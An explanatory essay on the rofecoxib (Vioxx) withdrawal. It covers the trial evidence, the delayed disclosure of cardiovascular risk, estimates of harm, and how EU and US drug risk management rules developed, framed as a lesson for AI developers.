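# Rofecoxib and risk management plans: should AI developers have to monitor risks that were unclear at release?

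## What happened with rofecoxib

Companies often release a product before anyone knows all of its risks. A trial of a few thousand people will miss some of the harms that appear once millions take a drug, and a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) is in a similar position when it releases a new model. Drug regulators have worked for decades on what duties the maker then has to the public. Their answer changed a lot because of rofecoxib, a painkiller that the American company Merck sold as Vioxx from May 1999 until 30 September 2004.

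Merck withdrew rofecoxib after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. About 80 million people had taken it by then. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* (Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom, 2004) called this the largest withdrawal of a prescription drug in history. Legislators in Europe and the United States later tightened the rules on how companies must study a drug's uncertain risks. Before rofecoxib went on sale, scientists already had a specific reason to suspect that it could harm the heart, but nobody ran a trial mainly to test this in the five years that followed.

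### Why the drug spared the stomach and might harm the heart

Rofecoxib is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), like ibuprofen and naproxen. NSAIDs ease pain and swelling but can also cause ulcers and bleeding in the stomach and gut, so a painkiller that avoided this damage would have been very valuable. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) cited estimates that such damage put more than 100,000 Americans in hospital and killed 16,500 every year.

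NSAIDs work by blocking an enzyme, cyclooxygenase (COX), which has two forms. COX-1 is always active and makes some substances that protect the stomach lining and others that help blood platelets clump. COX-2 appears mainly in inflamed tissue and makes the substances that cause pain and swelling. Older NSAIDs block both forms. A drug that blocked only COX-2 ought to relieve pain just as well without harming the stomach. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (El-Malah, Gineinah and colleagues, 2022) describes how eagerly drug companies took up this idea. Celecoxib (Celebrex) went on sale in early 1999, and rofecoxib followed within months.

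But COX-2 also acts in blood vessels. Platelets use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which makes them clump and narrows the vessels. Vessel walls make prostacyclin, which has the opposite effects, and COX-2 is the body's main source of it. Older NSAIDs lower both thromboxane and prostacyclin. A selective NSAID lowers prostacyclin but not thromboxane, so it might make clots more likely, and clots cause most heart attacks and many strokes.

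Langton and colleagues pointed out that blocking COX-2 might instead protect the heart, by calming inflammation in the fatty deposits that narrow arteries. No one could tell from theory alone which view was right, but there was already some evidence for the first step of the clotting theory. In a study that Merck sponsored in 1996–97, rofecoxib roughly halved the breakdown products of prostacyclin in the urine of healthy volunteers.

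Understanding the trial results requires a few statistical terms. Relative risk is the rate of an event among people who take a drug, divided by the rate among people who take something else or nothing. A relative risk of 1 means the rates are the same, and 2 means the rate is twice as high with the drug. Absolute risk is the chance of the event, and the difference between two absolute risks gives the number of extra people the drug harms. If a drug raises the yearly chance of some illness from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the relative risk is 2. It is also 2 if the chance goes from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, but then the drug harms a hundred times as many people. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so even a modest relative risk matters. Estimates come with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of values that fit the data. If that range includes 1, the data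 are consistent with the drug having no effect.

### VIGOR and the naproxen explanation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved rofecoxib in May 1999. David Graham, then an associate director in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, later told the US Senate that the label at approval did not mention heart attacks (Graham, 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*). He also cited study 090, a Merck trial from before approval, in which a low dose was associated with a nearly sevenfold increase in heart attacks. But the trial followed fewer than 1,000 people for six weeks, so that figure must be based on only a few heart attacks.

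Merck already had a much larger trial under way, called VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research), to test the drug's benefit for the stomach. Bombardier and colleagues enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis in 22 countries between January and July 1999. Half took 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose the FDA had approved for long-term use, and half took an ordinary dose of naproxen. Nobody took a placebo. The median follow-up was nine months.

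The researchers also considered risks to the heart. They wrote that clots might be rarer on the older type of drug, because selective drugs do not stop platelets from clumping. Independent committees reviewed every suspected case. But the researchers planned no separate analysis of these cases in VIGOR and were instead collecting them for a later pooled analysis.

Rofecoxib was clearly easier on the stomach than naproxen. Patients taking it had 2.1 ulcers, bleeds or similar events per 100 patient-years (a patient-year is one person treated for one year), against 4.5 on naproxen. The heart attack results were alarming, with 0.4% of the rofecoxib group having one, against 0.1% of the naproxen group. Deaths from heart and vessel disease were equal, at 0.2% in each group. Bombardier and colleagues presented the heart attack result as a reduction in the naproxen group, with a relative risk of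 0.2. They could equally have written that heart attacks were four to five times as common on rofecoxib, which would have given a doctor skimming the paper a different impression.

Because VIGOR had no placebo group, it could not show whether naproxen had protected the heart or rofecoxib had harmed it. Naproxen interferes with platelets, somewhat as aspirin does, so it could have been protective. But if rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, naproxen would have had to prevent about four heart attacks in five, which should have raised doubts. Regulators in Australia and elsewhere still accepted the naproxen explanation, and Langton and colleagues thought in hindsight that the regulators should have set up a way to investigate it.

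The published numbers were also incomplete. The VIGOR paper appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), written by the journal's editors, reported that the paper had left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. The paper's percentages reflected 17 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group and 4 in the comparison group, but the true count was 20 and 4. A memorandum disclosed in litigation showed that at least two of the paper's authors knew about the three cases by 5 July 2000, four and a half months before publication.

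The three missing heart attacks affected a reassuring passage in the paper. Bombardier and colleagues had written that much of the excess came from the 4% of patients whose history meant they should have been on aspirin, and that the difference among the other patients was not significant. All three missing cases were among those other patients. Including them changed the count in that group from 9 against 4 to 12 against 4, and raised the relative risk from 2.25 to 3.00. Even the higher figure had a confidence interval that just included 1. Bombardier and colleagues replied that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date fixed in advance, and they stood by the article. The editors answered that the article had never mentioned such a date.

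For every 1,000 people treated for a year in VIGOR, the rofecoxib group had about 24 fewer stomach and gut events than the naproxen group, including 8 fewer serious ones, and about 6 more heart attacks by the fuller count. VIGOR therefore did not prove that rofecoxib did more harm than good, but the question needed a fast answer because people took the drug for pain relief and most had other drugs to choose from.

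According to the chairman's opening statement in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), Merck finished the VIGOR trial in March 2000 and gave the findings to the FDA that June. The agency's advisers discussed them in February 2001, and rofecoxib's label changed on 11 April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the findings.

Merck kept promoting the drug in the meantime. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) describes an aggressive marketing campaign in the year from August 2000, when Merck also published VIGOR and asked the FDA to approve the drug for rheumatoid arthritis. In September 2001 the FDA wrote to Merck's chief executive to complain that the company's promotion played down the heart attacks. The drug's new label later left the risk out of the warnings section, and Graham testified that the label had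 no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

### APPROVe and the withdrawal

The argument ended with APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx), a trial reported in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005). It tested whether three years of rofecoxib would keep polyps from growing back in the large bowel. Unlike VIGOR, it compared rofecoxib with a placebo, so nobody could attribute a difference in heart risk to the other drug protecting the heart. It also used an ordinary dose, 25 mg a day, and patients took it for much longer.

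Of 2,586 patients, 1,287 received rofecoxib and 1,299 received the placebo. An outside committee that did not know which patients had taken rofecoxib confirmed 46 clotting events, mostly heart attacks and strokes, in the rofecoxib group and 26 in the placebo group. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92 (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). This is about 7 extra events a year for every 1,000 people on the drug. Ten people died in each group.

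Merck emphasized the timing of the events in its announcement. There were 22 events on rofecoxib and 20 on placebo in the first 18 months, then 24 and 6 after that. This is weak evidence that a year on the drug was safe. Bresalier and colleagues chose the 18-month division after seeing the data, and the confidence interval for the relative risk in the early period ran from 0.64 to 2.15, so the risk could have doubled from the start without the trial detecting it. Heart failure and fluid on the lungs, which the outside committee did not review, were already more common on rofecoxib at about five months. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), followed most patients for at least a year after they stopped treatment. It counted a slightly different set of events, with 59 on rofecoxib and 34 on placebo, and the ratio between the groups did not change much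 over time. The data were consistent with a risk that rose early and persisted for a year after treatment stopped.

The answer came partly by luck, because the trial's schedule followed from a question about polyps. El-Malah and colleagues write that it came "only by happenstance", but Bresalier and colleagues describe the heart monitoring as part of a planned assessment of rofecoxib's safety, under procedures that Merck had set up in 1998. Merck therefore had a plan for collecting the evidence, but it didn't have a trial designed to study heart risk and timed to give an answer soon. The researchers had also not set a formal rule for stopping APPROVe early, and the trial had about two months left to run when the safety board recommended ending treatment.

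Hardly anyone in authority expected the result. The European Medicines Agency had reviewed the COX-2 drugs and concluded in November 2003 that their benefits outweighed their risks. In August 2004 the FDA approved rofecoxib for children with rheumatoid arthritis. On 7 September, 23 days before withdrawing the drug, Merck faxed Australian doctors a letter to reassure them about its effects on the heart, as Langton and colleagues record.

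Some specialists still think withdrawal was the wrong response. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain* quotes Harlan Krumholz, a Yale cardiologist who testified against Merck in court, as saying the company should have released all its data and let patients decide. Alan Silman, a rheumatologist who sat on VIGOR's safety committee, also thought the drug should have stayed, perhaps with limits on who could take it. They have a point, since European regulators concluded in 2013 that diclofenac, an older NSAID, carries a similar risk to the heart, and it remained on sale with new cautions. The silence and delay before September 2004 did more damage than any failure to ban the drug outright.

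### What could have been known earlier

Two groups of researchers later examined when the combined trial data would have revealed the risk. Each used a cumulative analysis, which adds trials in the order their data became available and recalculates the pooled result at each step.

In *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled 18 randomised trials in people with arthritis or back pain, whatever the comparison drug, and counted heart attacks. In 2009, Joseph Ross and colleagues pooled 30 trials with 20,152 people. They used only comparisons with placebo, so naproxen could not affect the results, and counted deaths from any cause together with clotting events.

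| Data available by | Analysis | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2000 | Jüni and colleagues | 2.30 (1.22–4.33) |
| December 2000 | Ross and colleagues | 2.18 (0.93–5.81) |
| June 2001 | Ross and colleagues | 1.35 (1.00–1.96) |
| End of 2001 | Jüni and colleagues | 2.24 (1.24–4.02) |
| April 2002 | Ross and colleagues | 1.39 (1.07–1.80) |
| September 2004 | Ross and colleagues | 1.43 (1.16–1.76) |

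Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn rofecoxib several years earlier. They also tested whether a protective effect of naproxen could explain the VIGOR results. In 11 observational studies, people on naproxen had about 14% fewer heart attacks, far less than the reduction of about 80% needed to explain those results.

Their case is strong, but less clear-cut than the headline figure suggests. Their data to the end of 2000 included 52 heart attacks, 24 of them from VIGOR on the fuller count. When they split the trials by comparison group, the relative risk was 2.93 against naproxen and 1.04 against placebo. The placebo estimate was very imprecise (0.34 to 3.12), and a formal test found no significant difference between the comparisons, so the data were compatible with rofecoxib being harmful. But a Merck scientist in 2001 who wanted to believe that naproxen was protective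 could have found some support in this pattern. Merck's own researchers did so after pooling 23 trials with more than 28,000 patients and finding no significant excess risk except against naproxen, as Bresalier and colleagues note.

In the placebo-only analysis, the suspicion of cardiovascular risk was serious by the end of 2000, borderline by June 2001, and hard to dismiss by April 2002, when the label changed. Outsiders could not have done this analysis at the time. Six of the trials, which included 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe, were unpublished and came to light only through lawsuits, according to MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?*.

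Merck rejected the analysis, and its spokesman told MDedge that it "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions". All of its authors were working, or had worked, as consultants for people suing the company. This gave them access to the unpublished trials, but it is also a reason to check their choices carefully. Hindsight also makes this kind of analysis easier, since researchers already know which drug and outcome to examine. That objection has limited force here because VIGOR had pointed to both by March 2000. Later research using patients' health records also found that a signal was detectable well before 2004.

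### How many people did it harm?

Nobody knows how many people rofecoxib harmed, and the highest published estimate is more than forty times the lowest. Most of the difference comes from the estimates' assumptions and from whether they cover one country or the world.

Graham gave the Senate two estimates of the extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths from rofecoxib in the United States. The lower one, nearly 28,000, came from a study that compared rofecoxib with celecoxib in patients of the health insurer Kaiser Permanente. Graham called it extremely conservative, and it probably is, because a trial reported in early 2005 suggested that celecoxib also harms the heart. If it does, the comparison leaves out any harm the two drugs share. Graham reached the higher estimate, 88,000 to 139,000, by applying the risks seen in VIGOR and APPROVe to American use of rofecoxib. Graham also cited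 the cardiologist Eric Topol's estimate of up to 160,000, which included strokes.

Graham added that 30 to 40% of the people in the higher range had probably died. This estimate is less certain, because in both trials the rate of death from heart and blood vessel disease was similar with and without rofecoxib. However, neither trial was large enough to show whether the drug affected that rate.

*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger estimate of potentially 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes worldwide. It multiplies the roughly 16 extra events per 1,000 rofecoxib patients in APPROVe by the 80 million people who took the drug. But those 16 events built up over an average of 2.4 years on rofecoxib, and many of the 80 million took it briefly, for a sprain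 or period pain.

The total depends heavily on that assumption. If, for illustration, the average user took the drug for three months and APPROVe's yearly excess of about 7 per 1,000 applied from the first day, the worldwide total would be around 144,000. It would be 60,000 using the British regulator's estimate for COX-2 drugs as a class, reported by The Pharmaceutical Journal, of about 3 extra events per 1,000 patients a year. However, people with inflammatory arthritis have more heart disease to begin with than APPROVe's patients did, as Langton and colleagues observe, and that raises the total.

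Graham's higher range falls between these extremes. About 20 million Americans reportedly took rofecoxib, so the range implies 4 to 7 extra cases per 1,000 users, compared with the 16 per 1,000 behind the figure of 1.3 million. A US total in the tens of thousands, possibly above 100,000, seems the most that the evidence can support. Hospital statistics point the same way. *The Tell-Tale Heart*, a 2007 population study, reported that hospital stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5% while rofecoxib was on the market and closely tracked prescriptions for rofecoxib and celecoxib. This correlation adds little precision to the estimate because it does not show how much of the rise the drugs caused.

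In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims over the drug, without admitting fault. The company says it acted responsibly throughout.

### Unsuspected, unresolved or undisclosed

People who cite rofecoxib often disagree about what kind of failure it was, and each kind needs a different remedy. If nobody suspects a risk, the maker can only monitor broadly and take unusual reports seriously. If people suspect a risk but the evidence is unclear, the maker can design a study, set a date for the result and decide in advance how to respond. If the maker knows of a risk and doesn't disclose it, more research won't solve the problem, and the public needs disclosure rules and penalties for breaking them.

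Merck already suspected a cardiovascular risk when rofecoxib went on sale. The company had the prostacyclin result, and in 1998 it had set up committees to review heart attacks and strokes. Its staff were discussing heart risks in internal emails from 1997 onwards, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in California Healthline's *Internal E-mails Indicate Merck Was Aware of Vioxx Risks*. But the May 1999 label gave patients and most doctors no reason to worry.

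From approval until March 2000, the risk was suspected but unresolved, and the evidence for it was thin. VIGOR made the suspicion far stronger but did not rule out a rival explanation involving naproxen, so the risk was still unresolved at the end of 2000. By the middle of 2001, it remained unresolved only because Merck and the regulators had chosen not to keep a running total of results from the placebo-controlled trials that could have tested the naproxen explanation, all of which Merck held. After April 2002, when the first cautions reached the label, calling the risk unresolved is generous to everyone involved.

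"Undisclosed" describes some of the evidence better than it describes the risk as a whole. Merck had given the VIGOR data to the FDA, and a leading medical journal published the difference in heart attacks in November 2000, although the abstract's conclusion left it out. But some of the paper's authors knew about the three missing heart attacks by July 2000, and these became public only when the FDA released updated data in 2001. The six unpublished trials did not become public until the lawsuits. Withholding this evidence does not by itself show that anyone at Merck privately believed the drug caused heart attacks. Krumholz, who read the internal emails as an expert witness, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that "People believed in the drug."

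By September 2004, a placebo-controlled trial had confirmed the risk. Merck contacted the FDA on 27 September and withdrew rofecoxib three days later.

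## How drug risk management plans arose and what they contain

Risk management plans existed before rofecoxib was withdrawn in 2004, as the dates of the laws and guidelines show, although many accounts trace the modern practice of planning for a drug's uncertain risks to rofecoxib. Those accounts fairly describe the mood after the withdrawal. Bhasale, Sarpatwari and colleagues (2020) write in *Postmarket Safety Communication for Protection of Public Health* that regulators worldwide reconsidered their approach after it. Many then adopted a "life cycle" approach, in which a company plans for safety problems over all the years its drug is in use.

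### Regulators had started before the withdrawal

The European Union revised its drug laws on 31 March 2004, six months before Merck withdrew rofecoxib. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2004/27/EC* (2004) added a requirement that companies applying to sell a drug describe their arrangements for pharmacovigilance, which is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines in use. "Where appropriate", they also had to describe the risk management system they would introduce. The European Parliament (2004) had opened its file on the bill in 2001 and settled its position by 17 December 2003. A companion law of the same day as the directive, Regulation 726/2004, let the EU's drug agency ask a company to collect safety data from particular groups of patients during a drug's first five years on sale.

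Neither law defined a risk management system. Most of the content came from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agree on common technical guidelines. Its draft guideline E2E, dated 11 November 2003, already had the main parts of a modern plan (ICH, 2003). A company would list a drug's known risks, its suspected risks and the gaps in knowledge about its safety. It would then propose an action for each important item, with dates for reporting results.

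ICH finished *Pharmacovigilance Planning* (2004) on 18 November 2004, seven weeks after rofecoxib was withdrawn. The guideline does not appear to be a response to the withdrawal, because the final text has almost the same structure as the earlier draft. ICH made some of the language firmer and added advice to look up how often a suspected harm occurs in similar patients who do not take the drug. That advice would have been useful for a painkiller suspected of causing heart attacks, but it is ordinary epidemiology, and ICH did not mention rofecoxib when giving it.

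*Transnational pharmacogovernance*, a study of how drug policies spread between countries, instead attributes E2E to political pressure in Europe after the withdrawals of the cholesterol drug cerivastatin in 2001 and rofecoxib in 2004. Rofecoxib's withdrawal came too late to have prompted E2E, which ICH had already drafted in 2003. The study also points to a more likely origin in the work of two British regulators, Waller and Evans, who had introduced the term "pharmacovigilance specification". ICH used that exact term in its 2003 draft and replaced it with "safety specification" a year later.

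The American regulator, the FDA, had also started early, promising guidance on risk management as part of a 2002 agreement over the fees drug companies pay it. It issued three concept papers, held a public workshop in April 2003 and published three draft guidance documents on 5 May 2004, which it completed in March 2005. One covered "risk minimization action plans", which were voluntary programmes for the few drugs that needed more than a label to keep patients safe. The FDA's *E2E Pharmacovigilance Planning* (2005) followed in April.

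These drafts show little sign of influence from the dispute over rofecoxib, though it had been public since 2000 and could have affected some of them before the drug left the market. Cerivastatin had also given European politicians a reason to act three years before rofecoxib was withdrawn.

### What changed afterwards

The withdrawal did add urgency. Thomas Lönngren, then head of the EU's drug agency, called for independent networks to monitor drugs intensively, as the trade journalist Sarah Houlton reported at the time. The agency could do little alone, because it relied on the authorities of 25 member states to collect safety data.

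In November 2005 the European Medicines Agency adopted detailed rules for risk management plans in its *Guideline on Risk Management Systems for Medicinal Products for Human Use* (2005). It would have needed some guideline by then even without rofecoxib, because the 2004 laws were about to take effect. But the agency read the laws' phrase "where appropriate" broadly. It called for a plan with every application for a drug containing a new active substance, with most applications for a significant change such as a new use, and whenever a regulator requested one.

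The 2004 law required a company to describe its measures but did not clearly oblige it to carry them out. Regulators also lacked a clear legal basis for demanding plans for drugs already on sale. The European Commission began reviewing the whole system in 2004 and proposed a reform in December 2008, citing rofecoxib among other cases to argue for earlier detection of harm.

The result was the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2010/84/EU* (2010), which has applied since July 2012. Every application for a new medicine must now include a risk management plan proportionate to the drug's risks. Drugs approved before July 2012 are exempt unless a regulator decides otherwise. Regulators can make a safety study a condition of approval and set a deadline for it. They can also order a study of an approved drug if they have concerns about its risks. The order must state the study's objectives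 and timetable, and the company has 30 days to ask for a chance to object in writing. If the regulator confirms the order, the study becomes a condition of the drug's licence. The European Parliament and Council added that regulators should be able to review the licence of a company that misses a study deadline, and that stronger monitoring must not lead to premature approval. The European Medicines Agency has published summaries of risk management plans since March 2014, according to its *Implementation of the pharmacovigilance legislation*.

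The case that rofecoxib's withdrawal had a direct effect is strongest in the United States. After the withdrawal, the FDA and other federal agencies asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent scientific adviser, to examine how the country monitored drug safety. In September 2006, the institute recommended that Congress let the FDA require studies and restrict a drug's use, both at approval and later, and fine companies that did not comply. Congress gave the agency many of these powers in the FDA Amendments Act of September 2007, which devotes a whole title to drugs already on the market (U.S. Congress, 2007).

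The act also passed for reasons other than rofecoxib. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (P.L. 110-85)* describes the renewal of two fee programmes, due to expire on 1 October 2007, as the core of the law. Those programmes supplied 18% of the FDA's budget, so Congress could hardly let the bill fail, and supporters of drug safety reform could attach their proposals to it. In May 2007, while Congress was debating, a pooled analysis linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks and set off a second controversy.

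Rofecoxib was probably the largest single reason that the FDA gained the power to order safety studies after approval. In Europe, it helped turn risk management plans from statements of what companies intended to do into enforceable duties, though reform there took another six years and had other causes, such as slow and inconsistent decisions among member states. The idea of a risk management plan, its basic structure and its first basis in European law did not come from rofecoxib.

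### The parts of a European plan

In the European Medicines Agency's 2005 guideline, the core elements of a plan are a safety specification, a pharmacovigilance plan and a risk minimisation plan. Regulators have since revised the details, but *Risk Management Plans*, a 2022 account of one company's experience, lists the same core elements.

The safety specification summarises what the company knows and doesn't know about the drug's safety. It starts with how many people took the drug in trials and for how long, broken down by factors such as age, sex and dose. The company then works out how common a side effect would have to be for these trials to detect it. A standard rule of thumb is that if none of *n* patients had a reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in *n*. So if 3,000 people took a drug in trials and none had liver failure, the rate could still be about 1 in 1,000,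 which would mean about 1,000 cases among a million users.

The company must also name the groups it studied little or not at all, which often include children, pregnant women, very old people and patients with kidney or liver disease. It has to consider how people might use the drug outside its approved purpose, including by overdose or illegal misuse. If the company believes its drug lacks a known risk that similar drugs share, it has to justify that belief.

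A risk management plan covers only important safety concerns, meaning those that could change the drug's balance of benefit and risk or affect public health. It sorts them into three categories. An identified risk is a harm that the evidence adequately links to the drug. A potential risk is a harm that there are grounds to suspect but that has not been confirmed. The grounds might be an unexplained result in animals, a worrying difference in a trial, a cluster of reports from doctors, or the way the drug works. Missing information is a gap in knowledge that makes it harder to predict how safe the drug will be in ordinary use.

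The definition of an identified risk has become slightly stricter. In 2005 it required adequate evidence that the risk was associated with the drug. The definition in *Risk Management Plans* requires adequate evidence that the drug causes the harm, so a company can now keep a risk in the "potential" category for longer. The change matters less because important potential risks also call for further study.

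The pharmacovigilance plan explains how the company will study each concern. Every drug gets routine monitoring, in which the company collects reports of suspected harm, passes them to regulators and looks for patterns. The European Medicines Agency warned that this may not be enough when the suspected harm is already common among the patients who take the drug. A doctor may well suspect a new pill when a patient develops a rare skin reaction a week after starting it, but has no particular reason to suspect the pill when a 68-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack, and may never report it.

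For such concerns the company should consider extra work, such as following a group of users and comparing them with similar people on another drug, keeping a registry of patients, or running a randomised trial. For each concern the plan sets out the objective, the proposed action and the reason for choosing it, how the company will monitor progress, and milestones for reporting. The agency suggested basing the milestones on when a study could detect a harm of a given frequency with a given level of confidence. Setting milestones this way forces the company and the regulator to discuss how much risk they would accept.

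The agency usefully went further than ICH by asking companies to explain how they would make decisions once the results arrived and to discuss what different results might lead to. A company must therefore consider bad results in advance, though the guideline does not require it to commit to a particular response.

Some risks need action before anyone has finished studying them. For each concern, the company decides whether routine measures, such as the label, the patient leaflet and the packaging, are enough, and writes a risk minimisation plan if they are not. The agency gives the example of a drug known to cause birth defects, which no patient should become pregnant while taking. The label would stress contraception and recommend a negative pregnancy test before each prescription. The company might also give patients an educational pack and sell only a month's supply at a time. Stricter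 options include limiting the drug to hospitals or to patients on a register.

The company must then check whether each extra measure works. Ideally it would count the harms directly. Where it cannot, it can survey doctors to see whether they received the advice, or look at prescribing records to see whether they followed it. These substitutes are weaker, because a doctor may remember a warning and still ignore it. The company often cannot compare patients with and without a measure either, because withholding a needed precaution would be unethical. If a measure fails, the agency expects the company to try another.

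Under the 2005 guideline, the company had to update its risk management plan alongside its regular safety reports, whenever new information affected the plan, and within 60 days of reaching an important milestone or receiving a study's results. An update could close a concern that a study had resolved or add a new one. The agency acknowledged that only some risks are foreseeable, so the plan supplements the general search for unexpected harms.

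### What the FDA could order before and after 2007

The United States has no single equivalent of the European plan. Companies there can follow E2E, but they do not have to file a full risk management plan with every new drug. The FDA instead has separate legal tools, most of which it lacked when it dealt with rofecoxib.

Before the 2007 act, the FDA could require studies after approval only in a few situations. The main ones were drugs it had approved early on preliminary evidence of benefit, drugs it had approved on animal data because human trials would be unethical, and research in children. For an ordinary drug like rofecoxib, the FDA could ask the company to promise a later study while the company still needed its approval. Once the drug was on sale, the FDA could request a study but not require one. It also could not dictate changes to the label and had to negotiate them. Its main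 threat was to begin formal proceedings to withdraw approval, which was slow and too drastic a response to a risk that was only suspected.

According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, scientists urged the FDA to request further safety trials of rofecoxib, but the agency only had Merck add precautions to the label. The paper's criticism of this response is partly fair. The FDA had no power to order a trial, but it could have asked for one publicly and made a refusal embarrassing.

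The 2007 act changed this by creating the postmarketing requirement, a study that the FDA orders a company to carry out after approval. The agency can use it to assess a known serious risk, to investigate a signal of one, or to look for an unexpected serious risk when existing data suggest that there may be one. If the drug is already on sale, the FDA needs new safety information before it can issue the order. It can order an observational study only if reports and its own surveillance of health records would not be enough, and a clinical trial only if an observational study would not be enough. The company must give the FDA a timetable and report on its progress.

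The act also sped up label changes. When the FDA notifies a company of new safety information that belongs on the label, the company has 30 days to propose a change or explain why none is needed. If they cannot agree, the agency can order the change. The process should normally take about three months, compared with the 22 months that rofecoxib's label change took.

The FDA can require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) when it decides that labeling alone is not enough to ensure that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. A mild REMS might consist of a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. A strict one can allow only trained doctors to prescribe the drug, only certified pharmacies to dispense it, or only patients with a recent safe test result to receive it. The company must normally assess the strategy's effectiveness by 18 months, by three years and in the seventh year.

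A postmarketing requirement therefore produces evidence, while a REMS controls how a drug is used. The FDA can impose both on the same drug, but only through separate orders, each based on a finding about that drug. In Europe, a new medicine needs a plan by default, and the company must consider both kinds of measure in that one document. The American approach requires less paperwork for many drugs, but the European approach is more likely to catch a risk that nobody at the regulator has thought to ask about yet.

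The American agency can fine a company up to $250,000 for a violation, and up to $10 million in a single proceeding if the company persists. Even that maximum is small compared with the roughly $2.5 billion that Merck earned from rofecoxib in 2003. The agency has a stronger sanction, because a company in breach may not lawfully sell the drug.

### What a plan for rofecoxib might have looked like

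If the 2005 European guideline had been in force in the summer of 2000, just after Merck gave the VIGOR results to the FDA, Merck would have needed an entry for heart attacks in its risk management plan.

Whether rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk was identified or only potential would have been open to argument. The VIGOR result might have qualified it as identified, because the guideline accepted comparisons with another drug as evidence. Merck would have used the naproxen explanation to argue that the risk was only potential. Either way, the risk was plainly important. Merck could have listed it as a potential risk even before the drug went on sale, because the guideline's definition includes harms expected from a drug's properties, and Merck already had the prostacyclin result.

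The entry below is a reconstruction. Merck never wrote it, no regulator asked for it, and all of its dates, limits and thresholds are illustrative.

| Part of the entry | Reconstructed text, July 2000 |
|---|---|
| Safety concern | Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events; important potential risk. VIGOR found more heart attacks on rofecoxib than on naproxen. Protection by naproxen is a possible explanation. |
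| Objective | Find out whether rofecoxib doubles the rate of clotting events compared with placebo. |
| New study | Randomised trial of 8,000 people with mild arthritis, taking 25 mg a day or placebo for an average of one year. Both groups may take paracetamol. |
| Use of existing data | Every six months, outside statisticians pool all of Merck's placebo-controlled trials, published or not. |
| Rationale | Only a comparison with placebo can test the naproxen explanation. Doctors' reports cannot, because heart attacks are common in these patients. |
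| Monitoring | An independent board sees the trial results by treatment group and can stop the trial early under a rule fixed in advance. |
| Milestones | First pooled analysis in December 2000; first patient enrolled in January 2001; trial result by the end of June 2002. |
| Interim prescribing limits | No use by people who have had a heart attack, stroke or angina. No more than five days at 50 mg. No advertising to the public. |
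| Check on the limits | Review of prescribing records every six months. If more than 5% of users fall outside the limits, pharmacists need a signed statement from the doctor before dispensing. |
| Triggers for action | If the 95% interval in the pooled analysis lies wholly above 1, no new patients start the drug until the trial reports. If the trial confirms the risk, Merck suspends sales within 30 days unless regulators approve a narrower use. If the trial rules out a doubling, regulators may ease the limits. If the result is late, no new patients start the drug. |

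The triggers are stricter than anything in the 2005 guideline, which asked a company to discuss the consequences of a study but not to commit to them. The check on prescribing addresses a failure seen with rofecoxib, when doctors kept prescribing the high dose at the same rate after the label changed. The stopping rule fills a gap in the APPROVe trial, which had none.

The trial's size depends on how large an increase in risk it needs to detect. For two equal groups, the number of events required is roughly 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln RR)², where RR is the relative risk. The 1.96 sets the usual 95% standard of evidence, and the 1.28 gives the trial a 90% chance of detecting the risk if it is real. A relative risk of 2 requires about 88 events. The placebo group in APPROVe had 0.78 events per 100 patient-years. If a drug doubled that rate, the average across both groups would be 1.17, and the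 trial would need about 7,500 patient-years to record 88 events. A planner in 2000 would have had to estimate the background rate from other research.

A trial of this size was feasible, because VIGOR had enrolled about as many people in seven months. Recruiting for a placebo trial would have been harder, since people with arthritis want pain relief, and some ethics committees might have objected to a trial meant mainly to look for harm. But companies do run trials for this purpose. Langton and colleagues noted that Pfizer announced a major study of the heart safety of its own drug, celecoxib, soon after rofecoxib's withdrawal.

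The later analysis of Merck's placebo-controlled trials by Ross and colleagues suggests roughly when the first trigger might have operated. The confidence interval still included 1 in December 2000, was borderline in June 2001 and lay wholly above 1 by April 2002. The trigger would therefore have paused new prescriptions of rofecoxib by about then, more than two years before the withdrawal. The analysis matches the trigger only approximately, because it also counted deaths from any cause. Checking the data every six months also raises the chance of a false alarm above the usual 5%, so in the reconstruction this trigger pauses new prescriptions rather than ending sales.

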